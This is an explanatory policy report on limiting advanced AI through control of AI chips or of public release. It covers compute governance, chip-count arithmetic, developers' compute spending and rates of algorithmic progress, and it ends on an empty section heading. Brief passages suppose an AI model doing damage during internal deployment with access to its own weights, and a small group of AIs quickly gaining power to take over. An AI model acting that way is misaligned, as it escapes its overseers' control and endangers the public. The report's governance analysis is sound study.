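# Limiting advanced AI through its need for chips or its contact with the public

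## The two proposed limits and the conditions they must meet

Several proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from something its developers seem unable to do without. One candidate is the specialised chips that companies use to build and run the most capable systems. Another is contact with the public, since very large numbers of people use these systems. A government that controlled the supply of chips could act before a dangerous system existed, while one that controlled release could act only when a company wanted to release a finished system.

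### Models, chips and stages of use

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which no programmer writes by hand. Training is the computation that produces these numbers. A computer works through a large body of data, often text and images from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model does better. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model to get an answer or an action. The trained model is a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run it.

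*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to a model: data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into capability) and computing power, or "compute". Skilled staff are a further input, because someone has to combine the other three.

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it performs per second. If N chips each sustain s FLOP per second for t seconds, the run uses N × s × t FLOP, so a developer with a tenth of the chips can in principle reach the same total by running them ten times as long. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for this work in data centres and is far more powerful and expensive than the chip in a phone or laptop.

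Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips at once, while Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Inference, or running trained models, still makes up most of the total workload because so many copies run for so many users. They cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that put its share at 80 to 90 per cent. A chip shortage would therefore severely disrupt large training runs and mass-market services, but would barely affect someone running one stolen copy.

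A finished model can go through three stages of use. In internal deployment, only the company that made it uses it, for instance to write code or help with research. In a limited release, selected outside organisations get access. In a public release, the company either lets anyone who accepts its terms use the model or publishes the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model). A company need not go through all three stages, and some models are only ever used internally.

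### Four conditions

Each proposal rests on four premises. For chips, the first is that advanced AI depends on large numbers of AI chips. The second is that outsiders can see who has the chips and, at least roughly, what they do with them. The third is that some government, company or alliance can withhold the chips. The fourth is that there is no easier way to get the same capability, such as a method that needs far fewer chips or a supplier that nobody monitors.

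For contact with the public, dependence means that a developer cannot build advanced AI, or cannot pay for it, without a public release. Visibility is almost guaranteed, since a company can hardly offer a product to millions of people in secret. Control requires an authority with the legal power and the practical means to block a release. The easier route around this limit would be internal deployment or limited release. If a company can earn its money, gather its feedback and have the effects it wants without the public, then blocking the public release stops very little.

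Suppose a parent tries to stop a teenager from driving at night by keeping the car key on a hook in the kitchen. The plan works if the car will not start without the key, the parent would notice if the key were missing, the parent has the authority to keep it, and no friend has a car to lend. The plan fails if any one of these conditions is not met, even if the others are. For example, the car might also start from a phone, the teenager might return the key before the parent wakes up, or the teenager might own the car.

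In practice, a limit may meet the conditions only partly. If there were a slow and expensive way around a limit on chips, for example, the limit might delay advanced AI without preventing it. The value of the delay would depend on how people used it.

Regulators in most industries target products, either by barring the sale of goods that fail a specification or by making manufacturers pay for harm. Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to include such rules but doubt that they could prevent the most severe harms alone. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody could find every copy, and thieves could take weights that a company never released. A model could also do damage during internal deployment, where it may have easier access to private code and to its own weights. If they are right about internal deployment, a limit on public contact would not reduce some of the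 worst risks.

### The early dispute over secret development

Around 2010, writers on controlling AI tended to think that nobody would be able to detect its development. McGinnis (2010), in the law review essay *Accelerating AI*, was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted the world to give up the technologies that lead to human-level AI. McGinnis wrote that a nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies and takes substantial infrastructure and more resources than most non-state groups can find. AI, he argued, had many possible routes and would likely gain more, and institutions no richer than colleges were already working on it. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote. He concluded that verifying a worldwide ban was not feasible, and that even one country would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, "at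 least at current levels of technology". He wanted governments to fund research into harmless AI instead, through peer-reviewed grants like those in medicine.

The garage is slightly at odds with the rest of the essay. McGinnis made sufficient hardware one of his three premises for human-level AI, and expected computers to match the capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, presumably reconciles the two. If an ordinary machine eventually has enough computing power for a mind, AI still depends on hardware, but a regulator can't use that dependence to limit it.

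Shulman and Armstrong (2011) reached a similar view by comparing an AI race with the nuclear one. Nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Verifying an AI agreement would therefore require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout every participating state. States can also punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a country that secretly built a rapidly self-improving AI might become strong enough to withstand sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong still saw some hope for control, because states would have more to gain from it than from nuclear treaties, and early AI systems might help with enforcement.

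Miller takes the same side in *Singularity Rising* (October 2012), a book for general readers. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), he and McGinnis both held that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of fields) is much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. They say Miller also argued that most nations might break a treaty against AGI because secret development would be so easy, even though all of them had an interest in avoiding the nuclear war that a race could set off.

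The value of secrecy depends on how small a winning project can be. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, his review of Miller's book, Hanson noted that Miller considered only a single AI that goes from human level to vastly beyond it within weeks, days or even hours. Hanson doubted this scenario and compared it to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen on a private island out-invent every weapons developer in the world. On Hanson's view, a project small enough to stay secret would probably be too small to win.

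Sotala and Yampolskiy took up the secrecy claim while discussing mass surveillance as a way to enforce rules on AGI. They wrote that such surveillance raises ethical problems and would meet strong political resistance, and that how much of it the rules would need depends on how easily somebody could develop AGI in secret. They answered McGinnis and Miller in half a sentence, saying that cutting-edge high-technology research tends to require major investments, which less elaborate surveillance might plausibly detect. This was closer to a reservation than a rebuttal, since they offered no figures and repeated a few paragraphs later that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect.

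The wiki entry *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, records Scherer's 2015 argument that AI research could become open to regulation after all, because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in it. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that global regulation of chip factories could delay brain emulation, the running of a human brain as software. Emulation would take enormous computing power and hence ever more advanced chips, and the factories that make these chips are expensive and vulnerable to state action.

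Contact with the public also had early advocates, but they hoped it would make AI behave well and did not think of withholding it. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be closely tied to society and thought that fostering good values in society was the best protection available. Hanson wanted a legal framework that both humans and AIs would have an interest in upholding. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that there would be no time for gradual integration if a small group of AIs quickly gained enough power to take over.

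### How large-scale training changed the argument

Around 2010, developers began to train neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, on graphics chips. They kept adding compute because they found that it improved performance predictably. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report that the compute behind notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the report by Sastry and colleagues. The leading systems could no longer be developed in a garage. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is the easiest of AI's inputs to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain.

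A cluster for training frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) is detectable because of its bulk. It holds tens of thousands of AI chips and draws up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. The building can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its owner needs permits and a power supply. However, an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show which models run in a building, or whether it is used for AI at all.

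Chips are also physical objects, which makes compute excludable. A developer has to own them or rent time on them, and whoever holds them can cut a user off, if only by unplugging the machine. While one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. A published algorithm, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and the copies can't be recalled. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

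An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the capacity of the links between them. Talent is much harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly restrict what a government may do to control it.

Single companies dominate several steps in the supply chain. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on to print the finest circuit patterns. At the time of the 2024 report, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Newcomers cannot catch up quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A regulator therefore has few companies to deal with, which makes chips easier to trace and withhold, though the market could change.

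Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

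These are judgements rather than measurements. The bottom row shows why the argument for controlling chips favours acting early, because once training ends, the target of control is a file that is hard to detect. Several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading developer, and Heim and colleagues say it is healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards developers' interests.

Later work has built on this case. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and finds that states could probably verify many of them without speculative technology, though some would need major investment in new infrastructure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of training runs.

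The older worry survives, but it now concerns progress in AI more than hardware. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than advocates of deterrence acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test within weeks. No such sample exists for a rival's AI, and the cost-efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek came as a shock. An inspector could know exactly how many chips a country has and still not know what its best model can do, or whether a new method lets the country do more with those chips.

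Detectability and quantifiability help meet the visibility condition, while excludability and the narrow supply chain help meet the control condition. The dependence condition needs separate evidence that the most capable models require the most compute. None of the four properties rules out an easier way around the limit, and Sastry and colleagues list several among their proposal's limitations: better algorithms, better hardware, evasion, and small specialised models with dangerous abilities.

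Heim and colleagues answer part of this by separating absolute from relative capability. Research keeps lowering the compute needed for any fixed level of ability, so each level becomes cheaper to reach and harder to police. But as long as extra compute still increases ability, the most capable models of the day will probably come from a few developers with very many chips, and a regulator can watch those few. The regulator can therefore keep some control over the danger if it comes from whichever models are the most advanced at the time, but that control weakens every year if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability.

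## How many chips advanced AI needs

Leading developers behave as if the most capable models need ever more chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Forlini (2026), writing about the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that its success depends on access to compute. This spending shows how much compute companies find worth buying, but not the minimum number of chips that advanced AI needs.

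The number of chips needed also depends on their use. Developers use chips to run many experiments before the main training run, to do that training run, to train the model further with reinforcement learning and other methods, and to run copies of it. A limit on chips would affect these uses very differently.

### From FLOP to chips

A chip's design sets a peak speed, and a training run achieves only part of it, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The number of chips a run needs is

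chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 chips if each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of that for 100 days. An H100 has about this peak speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Over the 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips under the same assumptions. Lawmakers have written both FLOP totals into rules on AI.

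The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

| Total training compute | 40% of peak, 100 days | 10% of peak, 100 days | 40% of peak, 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 chips | 11,600 chips | 1,450 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 chips | 116,000 chips | 14,500 chips |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 chips | 579,000 chips | 72,000 chips |

Forty per cent is rather high for some hardware. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. That range is for the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips.

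Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training, and it uses chips less efficiently. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference and leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent of peak in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so both ranges are rough. At 10 per cent, 10^26 FLOP would take four times as many chips as in the worked example.

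A developer who can train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers without harming the model needs about half as many chips. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Developers can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, within limits. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a developer that trains for too long will finish behind a rival that started later with better chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must accept slower growth in training compute or use more chips.

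The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Under the worked example's assumptions, that run would need 145,000 chips, which is plausible because xAI's largest system held 200,000 chips in March 2025. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would lead to a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need more than 700,000 H100s for 100 days. Developers often keep these totals secret, so a run that large may already have taken place.

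Training compute has not grown steadily from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was putting more effort into the later stages of training, but it had not yet worked out how to scale them up and was under market pressure to release the model soon. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A regulator tracking only final training runs would therefore have wrongly concluded that the need for chips was falling.

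### How developers divide their compute

Before the final training run, a developer tries out ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the R&D compute budget is left for the final run. They took the total R&D compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents. They then estimated the training cost of the models each company released about three months later, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

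| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, the share falls to about 12 per cent. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments fail, wait in queues and need debugging, which leaves chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

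Even so, being the first to develop a model takes far more chips than a single training run. If a run of 10^26 FLOP accounts for a tenth of the R&D budget, and every chip costs the same per hour, the whole effort is equivalent to about 290,000 chips for 100 days, or some 80,000 for a year. Denain and Wu count all the training that went into a released model as part of the final run, so these estimates include reinforcement learning but can't show how large its share is.

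A developer that follows the leaders can skip many experiments, because it can learn which ideas worked from publications and rumours, or train its model on a better model's answers. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this explanation, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own model. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to draw a conclusion. If this explanation is right, a chip shortage would slow the leading developer more than the companies copying it.

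OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on rented compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's documentation. R&D took roughly three quarters of the 2024 total, and serving customers took most of the rest. Final training runs took about 7 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that by 2025 the company divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for around a billion users.

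Anthropic spent a larger share of its compute budget on research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch takes to mean all R&D compute, and about $2.7 billion on inference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

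The chip and cloud companies' estimates that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing therefore do not describe the leading developers. A cut in the supply of chips would directly reduce these developers' research unless they served fewer customers, which would lower their revenue. Most of the figures come from press reports and listing documents, so they may change. Anthropic now publishes a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and presents it as a measure that would help the public track AI development.

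Running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the best open-weight models that could run on a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier. Running very many copies, for example to do the work of a large research staff, still takes many chips, so a limit on chips could restrict the number of copies and thus how much work dangerous models do in total. FLOP are a poor measure of how many copies a set of chips can support, because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index that takes both into account.

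### The largest AI computer systems

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each at least 1 per cent as fast as the leading system of its day. The speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of that growth came from using more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and half from using better ones (1.6 times as fast each year). The largest number of chips in a leading system rose from 27,648 in January 2019 to 200,000 in March 2025, in xAI's Colossus. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, and the system drew 300 megawatts.

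Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It covers the largest systems better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than any total. If the trend continued, the leading system of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main obstacle, and think companies may respond by spreading training across several sites.

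By November 2026 the largest data centre had much more computing power than Colossus. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 96 sites, and measures each in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the combined speed of its chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest at 1.11 million, followed by OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at 1.02 million. The number of physical chips is probably much smaller, since one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch also treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, so a site's total may exceed what a single training run could use.

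Colossus 2 would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days if it could devote all its chips to the run at 40 per cent of peak. Spread over 100 days, the same run would use less than 3 per cent of the site's capacity. According to Epoch, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. On the same assumptions, it could complete the run in five or six weeks. Only the largest companies could manage a run of this size a few years ago, but it is now a modest job for any of them and feasible on Chinese chips.

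The developers' total holdings are larger still. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's supply, so a limit that covered only the leading developers would probably miss more than half. The rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

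### Could a few chips be enough?

All these figures describe current methods, and the human brain suggests that much more efficient ones may be possible. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* and concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100, is more likely than not enough to perform any cognitive task as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP per second is needed at less than 10 per cent.

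Carlsmith's main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and on his preferred estimates each one passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. He argued that learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling probably do not raise the total much. He also took neural networks that predict the activity of cells in the retina and scaled them up to the size of the brain, which gave a higher range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. He treated this as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

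The main range is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s, while 10^21 FLOP per second would take a million, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2. Carlsmith acknowledged that arithmetic speed is not the only constraint. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and each needs one byte of memory, storing them would take 100 terabytes, or 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Nobody knows whether a synapse needs a byte, but the claim that one chip can match one brain is at best true of speed.

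Carlsmith compared his method to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, though a better design might use fewer. Similarly, the amount he estimated would probably be enough, but the true minimum could be much lower. The estimate does not cover how to design such a system. Carlsmith stressed that creating or training one is a substantial further challenge, because training means running the system many times. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about five million games.

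A few AI safety researchers think that this further challenge will also need very little hardware. They point out that a person learns language, science and business within one lifetime. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, which 290 H100s could do in 100 days. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much. These researchers think language models need enormous amounts of computing and engineering because their learning algorithm is poor. A better algorithm might need less than a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that went into GPT-4 in 2022. By the formula, six H100s could perform a thousandth of that amount in 100 days.

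The comparison with a lifetime leaves out evolution, which found the learner's design before the thirty years began. Proponents reply that the design must be fairly simple, since it fits into a genome of about 25,000 genes that must also specify the rest of the body. They add that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks like one learning mechanism repeated many times. This is a reasonable argument that a compact algorithm exists, but such an algorithm could still be hard to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess.

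The argument also assumes that language models will stop improving before they reach superintelligence. Proponents hold that these models get most of their power from imitating human text, so they cannot go far beyond existing human knowledge. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2025, because language models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Reinforcement learning also does not rely on imitation in the same way. If the current approach does reach superintelligence, the number of chips it needs will matter even if someone later finds an algorithm that needs fewer.

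Proponents expect the algorithm to come from researchers who experiment with very small models and publish their results. No such algorithm is known, despite decades of work and billions of dollars in spending. Proponents concede that very profitable inventions are seldom feasible for long before somebody makes them, but they cite wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. At the frontier, finding ideas that work takes much more computing than the final training run, as OpenAI's budget shows. However, OpenAI's experiments are mostly meant to improve a known kind of model, so they are weak evidence about how much computing it would take to find a different kind.

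Proponents also expect that getting from the first impressive system of the new kind to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps no more than thirty person-years. This seems the least certain part of the argument. Language models needed years of refinement after they first became useful, and several rival designs have matched the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains came from scale. Proponents reply that these designs may all share the same limitation, but neither side can point to an example of the new kind of algorithm.

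If the proponents are right, tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, and a complete list of the world's large data centres would do little to help stop them. The chips already installed for today's models could also run very many copies of the new system. Proponents guess that the algorithm is 5 to 25 years away, but admit that nobody knows. For now, advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips because every leading developer uses methods that need them. That dependence could end with little warning, and a strict limit on chips might end it sooner by giving developers a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer.

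## How quickly the hardware requirement falls

The number of chips needed for any given capability falls every year, even if nobody finds a new kind of algorithm, because developers learn to train equally good models with fewer FLOP and chip designers make each chip faster. A limit that keeps a dangerous ability out of a small group's reach today may no longer do so in five years, even if everyone obeys it.

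### Where the savings come from

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. If training a model took C FLOP with last year's methods and takes C ÷ g with this year's, the efficiency gain is g. A developer who still uses C FLOP gets a model that would have taken g × C FLOP with the old methods, which researchers call the effective compute. Most estimates also count better training data, because well-chosen text saves compute too. For this reason, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

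Faster chips reduce the number of chips needed, but not the number of FLOP. Chip speed in the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 1.6-fold a year.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Somebody still has to train the teacher, but estimates usually include only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like very fast algorithmic progress. Ho points out that distillation lowers the compute a developer needs to match existing models but does not let the developer surpass them with the same compute.

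A developer can also use more computation at inference, by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this change was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute, though each answer takes much more computation. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use such reasoning well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predict unseen data about equally well after pre-training. Their capability scores are 127 and 149, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning.

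According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can already solve with it. More reinforcement learning also lets a model solve tasks that no amount of inference would. A rule that counts only training FLOP leaves out the extra inference, but a chip shortage would still limit how many people could use it.

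### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The usual baseline comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The data are thin because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Ho has since conceded that the method wrongly assumes all developers have equally good software at any one time, and that the true rate could be several times lower.

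Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. For each of about a dozen levels, he tracked the lowest amount of compute any model had used to reach it so far. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. However, the results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models.

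Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of ability that somebody has already reached, while progress at the frontier is the contribution of better methods to reaching new levels. Catch-up may be faster, since followers can distil the leaders' models and know that the goal is achievable. It is also more relevant to a limit on chips, which has to keep an existing ability from spreading.

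Critics replied that newer models may score well because their developers tuned them to the tests, and that reasoning models shift compute from training to inference. But in a comment on Scher's post, one of these critics forecast that the training compute needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability, even if they took different tests, and then estimates how much the compute needed to reach each level falls over time. Ho weighed all of these estimates and added a guess for the later stages of training, on which there is little public data.

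| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Common scale across benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher | Most efficient models at each level, plus earlier studies | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho | Judgement covering all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

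Controlled experiments give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed. These experiments avoid guessing about companies' secret training runs, but they leave out reinforcement learning and anything the leading developers have not published.

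### Why prices fall faster

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost four hundredths of a cent a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

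This rate measures the fall in what customers pay to run a finished model, not in the FLOP needed to train one, so it is not a rate of algorithmic progress. A company could train an enormous model, distil it into a small one and sell the answers cheaply, having used more training compute than ever. The price also depends on the cost of chips, competition and how much profit or loss the seller accepts. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down.

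*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It then looks only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves a decline of about threefold a year due to algorithms. That matches the baseline for training, but partly by coincidence, because the threefold figure here is for running models.

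### From 29,000 chips to 120

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of chips needed falls with it:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ r^t

The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the threefold yearly rate, the chip requirement would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years, so the same capability would then take about 120 such chips. The table compares this with Gundlach's rate of 1.6 and Ho's best guess of 10.

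| Years from now | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 18,100 | 9,700 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 11,300 | 3,200 | 290 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 1,070 | 29 |
| 4 | 4,400 | 360 | 3 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 120 | less than 1 |

The hardware for xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, 2,800 chips would cost about $100 million and 120 chips about $4 million, so the assumed rate determines whether only a large company could buy enough chips or a small one could too. If chips also become 1.6 times as fast every year, about 11 chips made five years from now could do the work of 120 of today's. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP also goes out of date as algorithms improve, though faster chips don't affect it.

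There are three reasons not to take the bottom of the tenfold column literally. First, at that rate, methods would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho himself finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms do not look that different. Second, a single chip might not have enough memory for the job. Third, the example assumes that the developer already knows which methods work. Finding them takes many more chips than the final run, as the leading companies' research budgets show.

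### What the same gains do for the largest developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, as in the example above. The performance effect lets every developer get more from the compute it has. If methods improved threefold each year for five years, a company that still owned 29,000 of today's chips could do what would now take seven million.

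In one illustration, developers spend different amounts on compute, and the biggest spender is the first to reach a new capability. As methods improve, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the biggest spender has a more capable model. This gives governments some warning, because if a dangerous ability appears first in a few large clusters, officials can study it and prepare before smaller groups get it. Whether they have enough time depends on the ability. A defence against an engineered virus could take longer to build than the next model that needs only a hundred chips.

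The cost of using the best models fits this account. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models rose three- to 18-fold a year because the models became larger and reasoned for longer, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell.

### Gains that need scale

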